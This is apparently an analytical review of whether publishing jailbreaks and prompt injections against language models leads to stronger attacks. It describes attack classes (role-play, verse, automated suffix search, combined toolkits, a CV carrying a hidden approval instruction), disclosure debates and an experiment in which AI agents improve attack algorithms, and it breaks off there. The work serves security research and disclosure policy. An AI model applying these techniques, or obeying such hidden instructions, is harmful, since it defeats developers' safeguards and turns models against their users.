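# Does publishing attacks on AI systems lead to stronger attacks?

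## Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the escalation claim

Companies that build large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests and add filters to catch what the training misses. Users and researchers have been getting past both since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Many publish their methods in academic papers, company blogs, code repositories and forum posts. Security researchers disagree about whether publishing attacks makes the systems safer. Part of the disagreement, and the subject of this section, is whether a published attack leads other people to build stronger ones.

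### Two kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input or method by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained or filtered it to refuse. The requests that worry people concern weapons and malware, but jailbreaks work the same way on trivial ones. Suppose a developer trains a quiz assistant never to reveal an answer before the player has guessed, and a player gets the answer anyway by asking for a scene in which a quizmaster rehearses his lines. The player has changed only the framing of the request. *Explained* (Kumari, 2026), a newspaper primer, lists such role-play alongside coded language, translation, and conversations that start innocently and drift.

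A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. One example is "Do Anything Now", a text that early ChatGPT users could add to almost any question, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Testers need a more precise threshold. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that attacks models to grade them, sets it in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) at more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemistry or hacking.

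In a prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user by hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. The model follows the candidate's instruction instead of the recruiter's. The attack doesn't have to overcome a refusal, because approving candidates is part of the model's job.

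Researchers usually score jailbreaks and prompt injections by their attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that get the forbidden result. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reported that a set of filters cut this rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent over 10,000 jailbreak prompts, according to Kumari. That figure doesn't measure how the filters would perform against adaptive attacks, which are redesigned to beat the particular defence they face.

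### Who looks for them

Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission, or in good faith, to find its weaknesses. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s. Academics do much of it. Researchers in Italy got 31 AI systems to ignore their safety controls by writing requests in verse, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026. Developers also employ their own red teams, pay outsiders for reports, and let government bodies test models before release. CNAS cites more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts against a single Anthropic defence.

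Hobbyists have other reasons. Verma and colleagues cite interviews in which people who attack models named curiosity, fun and concern as motives, along with professional and social ones. Some take public credit for their attacks, including the maker of the jailbreak that *Blind Compliance* (2026) analyses, who calls what he does research. Other people want the forbidden output itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks, and reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking.

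The public record is a poor guide to what attackers know. Academics and hobbyists mostly want readers, so they publish their jailbreaks, but anyone who plans to use one has a reason to keep it secret. The report in The Indian Express describes people who hoard new jailbreaks so that companies will not close the loophole first.

### How much a publication gives away

"Publishing an attack" covers at least four levels of detail.

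1. That a flaw exists. CNAS reports that researchers apparently jailbroke Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, within days of its release in June 2026, and gives no method.
2. The class of technique. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how models' refusals hold up over long conversations, names the kinds of framing that succeeded, such as presenting a request as academic work or as a simulation, and withholds the wording.
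3. The algorithm or code. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a method in February 2026 for producing jailbreaks against models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see.
4. The exact working prompt. *Blind Compliance* falls here, since its argument turns on the wording of one jailbreak and its authors judged that they could not make it without reproducing the text.

A proof of concept is a working demonstration of an attack, usually code or an exact prompt, so it belongs to the last two levels.

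The list does not rank the levels by danger. An exact prompt takes no skill to use, but it is also the easiest for a developer to recognise and block. Code takes more skill to use, but it can generate new prompts after the old ones stop working. One level can also lead to another. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) note in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a paper without usable tools is harder for weak attackers and weak defenders to apply, but often leads to further work that lowers this barrier.

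Researchers choose when to publish a flaw separately from how much detail to include. Full disclosure means publishing the flaw with its details, whether or not anyone has fixed it. Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. The period in which the parties agree to keep the flaw from the public is called an embargo. Under non-disclosure, the finder and the developer keep everything private, sometimes under a contract. *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, from CERT/CC, the oldest body that brokers such reports between finders and software makers, adds limited disclosure, in which the finder announces the flaw but withholds the proof of concept to slow attackers down. Coordinated disclosure was once called "responsible" disclosure, a term CERT/CC dislikes because it turns attention to who is good and who is bad. People in software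 security have long disagreed about which of these policies best protects the public, and AI researchers now face the same question.

### Why a fix means less for a model

A patch removes a flaw, while a mitigation only makes it harder to exploit. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that developers of ordinary software can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch resolves the flaw completely, and that automatic updates deliver it to users. This is much of the reason publishing software flaws tends to favour defenders, at least once the vendor has had time to act.

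David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection in any given site by writing the query so that the database treats whatever a visitor types as data and never as a command. A language model does not separate data from commands. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the stranger's CV as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Filters for known phrases help little because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction, and David C thinks it quite possible that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection.

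Jailbreaks persist for a related reason. Training gives a model an approximate boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, and CNAS points out that no approximation learned from examples is perfect. Companies also build their safeguards with much the same techniques, which would explain why verse worked on so many systems. When many systems share a weakness, there may be no single party to notify. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017) describes an advisory about a weakness common to every classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) trained by the standard method, gradient descent. CERT/CC staff could not say whom to ask for a fix, because the method's inventors had deployed nothing and nobody had a list of the products that used it.

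Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class from a few examples. They report that Google disagrees and says such fixes need long-term work across disciplines. Part of the disagreement is probably about the word "fix". Blocking one reported jailbreak and its near relatives is a much smaller job than removing the weakness that produced it. But blocking alone can still make jailbreaks much more expensive to find. In FAR.AI's tests of July 2026, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5, while the same search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above an estimated $14,000. That result covers only the attacks in that search, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a universal jailbreak that did get cyberattack help out of GPT-5.6 Sol.

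### The claim, and what it is easily confused with

Critics of publication often treat diffusion and escalation as the same effect. Diffusion means that more attackers use the published method unchanged, as when a thousand players copy the quizmaster scene. Escalation means that attackers build stronger methods because somebody published, used or blocked the original. This would happen if the developer blocked the scene and a player then wrote a program that generates new scenes until one gets through.

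The escalation claim is that publishing an attack causes attackers to have a stronger one by some later date than they would have had by then without the publication. Counting copied prompts does not test this claim. A new attack could be stronger because it succeeds more often against the same defended model, works on more kinds of request, or requires less money and skill. An attack can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another. For example, one that gets through a better filter but costs a hundred times as much is stronger in one sense, but leaves most attackers worse off than they were before the filter.

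The sequence of events in CNAS's analysis is easily mistaken for cause and effect. In January 2026 Anthropic reported a defence that had withstood red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. In February the AI Security Institute published its new method, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The stronger attack did follow the defence, but government testers built it, and the dates alone cannot show what prompted them or whether any criminal has used the result.

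### Routes from publication to harm

The simplest route is copying, in which a reader uses the published prompt or code before the developer has responded. Copying alone spreads an attack without making it stronger. Both severity scales the industry drafted in 2026 take this risk into account. Anthropic's draft gives the top score for discoverability to a technique that is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be, and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026) describes a similar scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that runs from attacks requiring great expense or special access up to ones anyone can look up.

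Publicly documented attack techniques can be combined into new, working attacks with little effort. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a toolkit that combines more than 60 such techniques. FAR.AI's staff used it to run 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. They found 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, including 63 from random assembly with no human steering, and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, including 18 from random assembly. To count as escalation, the combinations would also have to work better than the individual techniques, and real attackers would have to be combining them.

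Publication may also draw in newcomers, since a clever jailbreak is interesting to read about and can appeal to people's curiosity and sense of fun. A few of them may go on to invent their own methods, but some will be defenders. *Blind Compliance* defends its own publication by arguing that jailbreaks already circulate freely among enthusiasts, so a paper was more likely to give security researchers new angles than to spread the attacks.

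Publication could also lead to stronger attacks by prompting developers to improve their defences. When a developer blocks an easy attack, anyone who still wants the output has a reason to develop a harder one that was not worth the effort before. This is the most distinctive part of the escalation argument, but it has two weaknesses. First, an attacker whom one model refuses can switch to a less guarded model, or to an open model whose safeguards anyone can remove, without inventing a new attack. Second, a developer who learned of the attack from a private report or its own logs would also block it, so keeping the method secret would not remove the incentive.

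Finally, publication could help automated attackers, which are programs that generate and test attacks by themselves. Each documented technique gives a toolkit like FAR.AI's one more component. Language models can also write attacks, and because they are trained on text from across the internet, they may learn a published method even if no human attacker has read it. This last possibility is more a plausible inference than something that has been observed.

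### What attackers would have known anyway

Each of these routes is a claim about what publication changed, so testing it requires knowing what would have happened without publication, which cannot be observed. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for cases in which the attacker would have acquired the knowledge anyway. This can happen through independent rediscovery, in which a second party finds the same flaw without learning of it from the first, and the effect grows when attackers share what they find. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and its partner agencies warn in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because malicious actors may find the flaw on their own.

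Whether publishing an attack leads to stronger ones will depend on who reads about it. An unskilled attacker cannot use a technical paper, and an expert may not need it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. That seems right for the spread of existing attacks. Escalation requires a more capable reader, who can improve on the method but is unlikely to have reached the same point alone.

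Researchers often justify publishing an attack by noting that it is already public. *ADVERSA* gives this reason for notifying no company before publication, as its successful framings were already in the literature. One more paper may well make little difference, but the framings are in the literature because earlier researchers published them, and each of those researchers could have said much the same. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore want researchers to disregard whether someone else would publish the attack and to ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. Estimating the effect of a single paper means comparing the world with one that lacks only that paper, but estimating the effect of a norm of openness requires a comparison with a world without the whole body of published attacks, which no study can observe directly.

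## Arguments and models of when publication helps attackers

On 24 November 2025, Disesdi Susanna Cox, who writes a newsletter on AI security, argued in a post called *AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem* that red teams arm attackers when they put their libraries of test prompts online. OPSEC, or operational security, means withholding information that an opponent could use. Daniel Miessler (2025), who also works in AI security, replied the same day in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*. They disagree about most of the points that more formal treatments try to settle.

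### Cox against Miessler

Miessler quotes Cox as arguing that disclosing successful prompts makes nobody safer, and that a firm with a public prompt library endangers every client it has ever had. Her first reason is that these attacks can't be patched, because a developer who hardens a system against one prompt, or 50,000, leaves a nearly infinite number of variants that still work. Her second is that an attacker can start from a published prompt and keep changing it until a version gets through, so even a blocked prompt is useful.

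Miessler accepts that no complete fix exists, but argues that defences which stop 50 to 90 per cent of attacks are still worth having, and that defenders build better ones when they know how attacks work. He also doubts that attackers need help from published attacks. He says anyone who wants to attack at scale has long known how to write a program that combines and varies attack strings, and can now get a language model to build one from a single request. He adds that the testers he knows publish only techniques or categories, and keep private the prompts that worked against real customers. Cox's charge and Miessler's denial are both claims about what red teams usually do, and neither writer offers a count.

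Miessler also gives what he thinks is the best version of Cox's case, which is that a prompt injection might be more like a zero-day, a software flaw the vendor hasn't fixed yet, than like a module of Metasploit, a free toolkit of ready-made exploits. Security people mostly agree that zero-days shouldn't be made public straight away, while Metasploit has been openly available for years. Neither comparison fits well. Metasploit modules mostly attack flaws that vendors have already patched, so users can protect themselves by updating, whereas no update fully closes a prompt injection. But a zero-day is dangerous largely because defenders don't know about it, and defenders can read a public prompt library as easily as attackers can.

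Cox's first premise has good support. David C takes a similar view of prompt injection, and *NIST Published The Mathematical Proof Of My AI Security Work* (Cox, 2026) cites a journal article by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the American standards institute NIST. Cox says the article proves that for any guardrail (a filter or rule placed around a model), some prompt breaks it. The proof leaves open how long an attacker would have to search for that prompt. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could jailbreak every system it tested, but that the time needed on some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. That is about a fortyfold increase, and it happened without anyone having a patch. Cox goes further than the proof when she calls guardrails worthless and monitoring the only workable defence. Monitoring also requires some idea of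 what an attack looks like, which published attacks can provide.

None of this shows that the public had to see the prompts. A government tester can tell a handful of large developers directly what it found, and those developers can change their models. Prompt injection is different because the people who need the information include everyone who has connected a model to email, documents or a customer database. Miessler mentions enterprise, start-up and hobby applications, and no one has a contact list covering all their developers. So his argument that defenders learn from attacks is stronger for prompt injections than for jailbreaks, where a private report can reach most of the people able to act on it.

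The evidence for Cox's second premise is thinner. She repeated it in 2026, writing that slight changes to a tested prompt will "virtually always be enough" to produce a new attack, and cited her paper with Niklas Bunzel, *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025). The paper draws on earlier research into image classifiers, which found that the inputs that fool a classifier lie in large connected regions and that the regions for different models overlap, so an attack built on one model often works on another. Cox and Bunzel conclude that testers cannot cover the whole space and should choose a varied set of stand-in models to test with. They ran no experiments, and the paper doesn't discuss prompts or disclosure. It's plausible that successful prompts cluster in the same way, but this is an extrapolation.

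Her two premises are also in tension. If working prompts are so common that attackers never run out, an attacker who starts from a random guess will soon find one, and the published library helps him little. If they are rare, a published prompt is a valuable starting point, but blocking known prompts is also worthwhile for a defender. The premises are consistent only if working prompts are rare overall but clustered, which is roughly what the research on connected regions would suggest. In that case, an attacker can easily reach variants close to a published prompt, but a filter trained on that prompt is also most likely to catch those variants. Who gains more depends on how fast the defender retrains and how far from the published prompt the attacker has to move, and only an experiment can settle that.

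In *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution* (May 2026), Cox described a method for mapping the weak points of an AI system from public knowledge alone, and said that attackers could use it too. She gave two reasons for publishing it anyway. She had privately warned the heads of AI security companies for more than a year and they had ignored her, and capable states had most likely worked out the method already. Advocates of full disclosure have long given the first reason, and the second is close to Miessler's point that attackers already know. Her position may be consistent, since a general testing method may be more useful to defenders than a list of prompts. But she also wrote that adversaries had already had almost six months to use her earlier paper, implicitly conceding that publishing a method can help attackers.

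Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, counts more than 2,000 automated red-teaming systems and says that nearly all of them work against any model. If so, Miessler is right that an attack engine is no secret. The claim that they work against any model looks dated for universal jailbreaks, since FAR.AI's search in July 2026 found none on two of the newest models. Skill also still matters. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, the firm's expert-guided attacks work better than its automated ones and carry over better from one kind of harm to another. Gleave thinks people are still better at distinguishing a pattern that will generalise from a lucky hit. A paper that explains such a pattern could therefore give a mediocre attacker an insight that his software can't supply. Miessler partly allows for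 this when he says that researchers aren't telling "most attackers—especially the good ones" anything new.

He also cites a study of whether offensive tools help attackers or defenders more. His own AI system carried it out, with 32 agents arguing each side. He calls the results mixed, although they leaned towards defenders. The study is weak evidence because the agents argued from existing writing and added no new observations of attacks.

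### Weighing help to attackers against help to defenders

Cox and Miessler are both estimating how much a publication helps each side. Peter Swire, a law professor, proposed this approach for security in general in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He wanted to explain why computer experts distrust "security through obscurity" while armies keep their plans secret. His answer was that disclosure can help attackers and defenders to different degrees, depending on the field. He rated the help to attackers as low and the help to defenders as high for open-source software, and the reverse for military operations. Cox in effect treats prompt libraries like military plans, while Miessler treats them like open-source software.

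Swire then argued that a hidden defence works best against a first attack. It loses value as attackers make more attempts, learn more from each one and share what they learned, and it regains some of that value if the defender keeps changing it. Most of these factors make secrecy less useful for chatbots. An attempt costs almost nothing, the model's reply shows at once whether it worked, and enthusiasts trade results on forums. This suggests that keeping a simple jailbreak secret delays attackers only briefly. Keeping an expensive attack on a well-guarded model secret can delay them longer, because fewer people can make the attempts and the developer may change the safeguards before they finish.

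Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, put a harder question in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004). When a well-meaning researcher discloses a software flaw, attackers exploit it against everyone who has not yet installed the patch. Call the harm from that public phase P. If the researcher stays silent, there is some probability r that an attacker finds the flaw independently. The attacker then does secret harm S until somebody notices, and the public phase follows anyway. If no attacker ever finds it, the harm is zero. Disclosure reduces total harm only if

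r × (S + P) > P.

If the public phase does four times as much damage as the secret one, disclosure reduces expected damage only when the chance of independent rediscovery is above 80 per cent. If the ratio is reversed, the threshold is 20 per cent. Rescorla also looked at vulnerability records and found no clear evidence that finding and fixing flaws had made software better, as one would expect if there are so many flaws that removing a few makes little difference.

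Some features of language models raise P in his inequality, and others lower it. Cox's argument raises P, because the public phase never quite ends if a mitigation leaves variants that still work. A model also probably has more flaws than any ordinary program. But most people use the leading models through the developer's own servers, so a mitigation reaches all of them at once, which makes P much lower than it was for the software of 2004. Hosting also makes a third course more attractive than it was for Rescorla: a developer can act on a private report and change the model without telling anyone what changed. Rescorla had to account for attackers learning about a flaw from the patch itself. Publication then needs some other justification, such as warning other developers, informing users, or pressing a company that would otherwise do nothing.

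Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the benefit of disclosure depends on whether a defender can find a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. Software does well on all three, and they warn that AI researchers who adopt its norms of openness may be relying on conditions that no longer hold. This warning doesn't rule out publishing attacks. A jailbreak of a hosted chatbot is closer to a software flaw than many of the dangers they had in mind, because a known party owns the system and can change it quickly.

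*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) questions how much control anyone will have over timing. It notes that coordinated disclosure protects defenders by giving them a head start, and that this becomes harder when attackers and defenders get their capability from the same AI model. It treats the release of such a model as a Stackelberg game, in which the laboratory first commits to a release window and the other players then respond. The paper is about releasing models, not publishing attacks, but if a new model can find a flaw for anyone who asks, an embargo on a researcher's write-up protects little after the model is out.

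### "Somebody would have found it anyway"

Researchers also appeal to Rescorla's r, usually without giving a number, when they justify publishing an attack. The best-known example is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, in which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built an automated search for strings of text that made a model likely to comply with a request when added to it. They developed the strings on small open models and then tried them on commercial ones. The attack success rate reached 84 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66 per cent on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1 per cent on Claude. They told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and they released their code.

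Zou and colleagues wrote in their ethics statement that the techniques were easy to implement, had appeared in similar forms before, and "ultimately would be discoverable by any dedicated team" set on misusing a model. They added that handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so the extra harm from publishing was small for the time being but would grow as models began to act on their own.

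Other parts of the same paper make this look less certain. Earlier attempts to automate such attacks had mostly failed, and one group of capable researchers had reported that it could not get reliable results. On one test where the new method succeeded 88 per cent of the time, the best earlier method managed 25 per cent and two others never succeeded. Zou and colleagues ask why attacks like theirs did not already exist, given how simple the ingredients were. They suspect that researchers had been working on easier problems, such as fooling text classifiers, and that models worth attacking in this way had only just appeared. That explanation supports their defence, because it implies that more people were about to start looking. But dedicated teams had already looked without finding the attack, so even if others would "ultimately" have found it, that might have taken a long time.

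The claim that others will eventually find an attack is of little use without an estimate of when. If a criminal group would have built the same tool 18 months later, publication gave criminals up to 18 extra months with it and developers 18 extra months to prepare. If the interval was only two months, neither side gained much. Studies of rediscovery in ordinary software try to measure such intervals, but attack papers rarely do more than assert that the interval is short.

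The defence that any dedicated team would discover the attack also weakens the case for publishing, if taken at full strength. The developer's own red team would discover the attack too, so the paper would teach defenders as little as it teaches attackers. Researchers who use this defence need a reason why defenders would have been slower. Zou and colleagues gave one when they pointed out that developers had trained their models mainly to resist tricks typed by hand and had paid little attention to automated search. That gap in defenders' testing seems to me a better argument for the paper than the claim that attackers were about to find the attack themselves.

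Zou and colleagues expected the particular strings in their paper to stop working because the companies they notified had seen them, but said it was unclear whether anyone could fix the underlying problem. Since the code could produce new strings, notifying the companies protected users mainly against readers who copied the examples, and hardly at all against readers who ran the code.

By 2026, authors more often said that an attack was already public, as *ADVERSA* and *Blind Compliance* do, than that someone would soon discover it. The claim that an attack is already public is easier to check, and it is often true of a technique on its own. It applies less to a paper that collects, tests and ranks known techniques, because knowing which of sixty public methods works against a current model is new information.

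### What defenders learn from another jailbreak paper

Some people who research attacks doubt how much publishing them helps defenders. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), an essay for a leading machine-learning conference, compares the field to the years when laboratories competed for small improvements in their scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. It argues that most new jailbreak papers exploit a well-known weakness slightly better. Researchers already know that role-play works on models, so they learn nothing from another fictional scenario, and the same is true of another encoding. The essay sees just as little value in showing that a small change gets a blocked attack working again, because everyone knew the block had not removed the weakness.

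The author would still welcome papers that break a defence whose makers claim it is robust, or that examine new kinds of system, such as agents. The author also says that, years after Zou and colleagues published, researchers testing a model's robustness still use their original method rather than its many successors, which improved on it only marginally. So the paper did lead to further attacks, but academics built them and, by this account, made little progress.

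The essay also reports three objections from colleagues. Some said researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so advising them to write only important papers may change little. Others thought incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough, and the author largely agrees. The third objection was that systems are getting harder to break. The author accepts this but attributes most of it to closed products with many components, which also make it harder for outsiders to learn why a defence works.

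*How (not) to hack AI?*, a critique from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that too much of the literature is about attacks that use advanced optimisation, and that researchers have mostly ignored the long conversations through which ordinary people get models to misbehave. If that is right, much of the published work is of limited use to both defenders and attackers.

Neither critique is a guide to which papers are dangerous. A paper that raises a success rate by 5 percentage points on an old model is dull and probably harmless. The ICLR Blogposts essay calls for papers that discover new classes of weakness, but such a paper may also be the most useful thing an attacker reads that year. Small variations that get past a block the developer has just put in place probably have the worst ratio of harm to learning. As the essay explains, they teach defenders almost nothing, yet they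 give anyone who copies them a working attack for a few weeks. Researchers could report that the block failed without publishing the variation, and lose little of scientific interest.

### When an attacker saves a jailbreak for later

All of these arguments assume that attackers use whatever attacks they have. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay with a small mathematical model, drops that assumption. Using a jailbreak may "burn" it, because use makes it easier for the developer to discover and block. Models are also becoming more capable, so the same jailbreak will be more useful next year if it still works. An attacker with a strong jailbreak therefore has to decide how long to wait before using it.

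The model has two parameters. The half-life h is the number of months after which the jailbreak has an even chance of having stopped working, whether because the developer improved its filters, somebody else reported it, or it failed on a newer model. The doubling time τ is the number of months in which model capability doubles. The essay assumes that each doubling adds one unit to what the attacker can gain, so a jailbreak worth $100 today is worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting Δ months, compared with using the jailbreak now, is the chance that it survives multiplied by its increased worth:

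U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best delay of h/ln 2 − τ, or no delay if that is negative. Waiting therefore helps the attacker only when the half-life is longer than about 0.69 times the doubling time. The essay uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, taken from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks models can complete. With that figure, an attacker should immediately use any jailbreak that has a half-life under three months.

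| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Value compared with immediate use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | almost none | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 60 months | 82 months | 7.8 times |

The last row uses a half-life of five years, the median survival time that the essay cites for secret software exploits. The essay's author concludes that people may be overestimating today's safeguards, because they see only the attacks that their owners were willing to reveal.

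The model implies that publishing attacks can make misuse come sooner but also reduce it. Suppose an attacker holds a jailbreak with a half-life of 12 months. Researchers then begin publishing related attacks, the developer strengthens its filters in response, and the half-life falls to six months. The attacker's best delay drops from 13 months to 4.4, and his maximum expected gain drops from 1.9 units to 1.2. If publication pushes the half-life below three months, he stops waiting and uses the jailbreak immediately. A rush of attacks after a disclosure is therefore hard to interpret, because it could be a sign that the disclosure is working.

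All of this depends on publication speeding up the repair. If the developer ignores the paper, the attack's half-life stays the same and other attackers gain a method they did not have to develop. A private report that leads to the same repair would shorten the half-life just as much without revealing the method to other attackers. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that company reporting programmes usually bind the finder to a secrecy agreement that prevents them from telling other developers. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models may then be fixed at one company and keep its full half-life at the others.

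The moderate delays in the table depend on the assumption that the gain from misuse grows linearly, though the essay says it might grow faster or slower. If the gain doubled whenever capability doubled, the attacker should use his jailbreak immediately when its half-life is shorter than the doubling time, and wait forever when it is longer. The model also leaves out impatience. An attacker with a 12-month half-life who also has a 50% chance each year of being arrested or losing interest should act as if the half-life were six months, and I doubt that any criminal would hold a jailbreak for the 82 months in the table's last row.

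The attacker in the model uses his jailbreak at a single moment. A careful attacker might use it a little now and more heavily later, which loses him nothing unless light use is likely to expose him. The model also includes only one attacker. If several groups have the same jailbreak, each has a reason to use it before another group gets it patched by using it, so they all wait less.

The half-life and the doubling time are also connected, since the new model that makes waiting worthwhile may be the one on which the jailbreak fails. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models act as human jailbreakers in more than 600 attacker-target pairs. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell once the target was more capable than the attacker. An automated attack built on today's model may therefore fail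 against next year's, although its owner can upgrade the attacking model too. Davies reports only a weak correlation between a model's scores on capability tests and its resistance to jailbreaks, and attributes improvements in resistance to engineering effort. Both findings can be true, since Panfilov and colleagues varied the attacker as well as the target. If Davies is right, the half-life will depend on how much each company spends on defence, and an attacker would do best to save jailbreaks for the companies that spend least.

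The essay has no data on hoarding. Its author thinks it "reasonably likely" that well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, by analogy with software exploits. The Indian Express found people who hoard new jailbreaks, but because they don't want to lose them. The possibility of hoarding makes it harder to tell whether publishing attacks leads to stronger ones. For example, someone who already has a strong attack may start using it after a much weaker one is published in March, because the developer has started fixing vulnerabilities. An observer who sees the strong attack in use in June may wrongly conclude that the weaker one led to it, when publication affected only when the attacker used it.

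### Can a weak attack provoke a stronger one?

Some people worry that even a weak attack does harm, whether someone publishes it or only tries it, because it provokes others to build better ones. The closest source for this is Davies, who observes that attackers and defenders develop together and that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve. Davies does not say that weak attacks cause this trend. The rest of the argument has to be inferred, and it could work in two ways.

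In the first case, the weak attack alerts the defender. An attacker might have a choice between a simple jailbreak that costs $58 to find and an elaborate one that costs $14,000 (roughly FAR.AI's figures for a poorly guarded model and a well-guarded one). While the simple one works, the attacker has no reason to pay for the other. If somebody publishes the simple one, or uses it so clumsily that the developer notices, the developer blocks it. An attacker who expects to make $1,000 then gives up or moves to another model, while one who expects to make $100,000 pays for the elaborate jailbreak. The developer's fix therefore leads to a stronger attack, but it also stops most of the attackers.

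Studying only the attacks that still succeed would overstate escalation, because their average quality would rise sharply partly as a result of weaker attackers dropping out. Escalation includes only attackers who built something they would not otherwise have built, and they must have wanted that particular model badly enough to keep attacking it. Davies found models with openly available weights about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, so the pressure to escalate is greatest for tasks that only the best closed models can do.

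The same repair can follow without any publication, so the argument, if it is sound, implies that defending a system provokes attackers. Hardly anyone concludes from this that developers should leave their systems undefended. Publication would have an effect of its own if it led to repairs that private reports don't, for example because a company fixes only the flaws that embarrass it. It would then deserve credit for blocking the easy attacks as well as blame for the more difficult ones.

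The second route is that a weak attack shows other attackers that a target can be breached. Whether this changes their behaviour depends on what they believed before. Suppose an attacker would gain $50,000 from a jailbreak, but searching for one costs $14,000 and he thinks he has a 20 per cent chance of success. His expected gain is $10,000, less than the cost of the search, so he does not try. Then he reads that somebody has broken the same model, and raises his estimate to 60 per cent. His expected gain is now $30,000, and the search is worth the money. He has learned only that a flaw exists, so withholding the details of the technique would not have stopped him.

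News that an attack succeeded can encourage other attackers even if the method stays private. This effect should be weak for most systems, since attackers learn nothing from news of one more jailbreak when testers have broken every model they tried. It should be strongest for a model that has resisted serious attempts for months, where even a narrow or unreliable success would change people's minds about whether the model can be broken. The work of Zou and colleagues may be an example. Several groups had tried to automate jailbreaks and got poor results, and a convincing demonstration would have encouraged others to continue even if the code had stayed private. Reports of failure have the opposite effect, because an attacker who reads that a $14,000 search found no successful attack on a model has a good reason to spend money elsewhere.

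A weak attack can also delay a stronger one. Economists who study attacks on software describe a work-averse attacker, who keeps reusing a tool as long as it is profitable. If a mediocre jailbreak is free and still works, such an attacker has no reason to develop a better one until the model's developer blocks it. The period to watch is therefore after the block, when people who relied on the old method may return with a new one, move to a different model, or stop.

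## Experiments on what attackers and defenders gain from published attacks

Researchers can test the effect of publication on a small scale by giving one attacker the published methods, withholding them from another, and comparing the strength of their attacks. These laboratory experiments are useful because nobody can observe how attacks would have developed since 2022 without the jailbreak papers. Most of the attackers in them are AI agents, which are language models that write and run programs on their own. Experimenters can control an agent's starting knowledge more easily than a person's, although agents also bring whatever they learned in training.

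### One published method or thirty-three

The closest thing to a direct test is *Claudini* (2026), in which researchers in Tübingen, London and elsewhere asked AI agents to improve on the type of attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. In that type of attack, a program searches for a string of text that pushes a model towards a chosen reply. The agents wrote the search programs, not the strings themselves. They ran the programs within a fixed computing budget, looked at the scores and tried again, about a hundred times in the main runs.

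The score, called the loss, measures how unlikely the target model is to give the chosen reply when it is given the string. A lower loss is better for the attacker, and a loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to give that reply. Each reply was ten random tokens, so a good score had to come from a better search rather than a quirk of a particular sentence.

In one condition, the agent started with working code and scores for 33 published methods. In the other, it had only Zou and colleagues' original method and internet access.

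| Attacking agent | Best loss with 33 methods | Best loss with one method and the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

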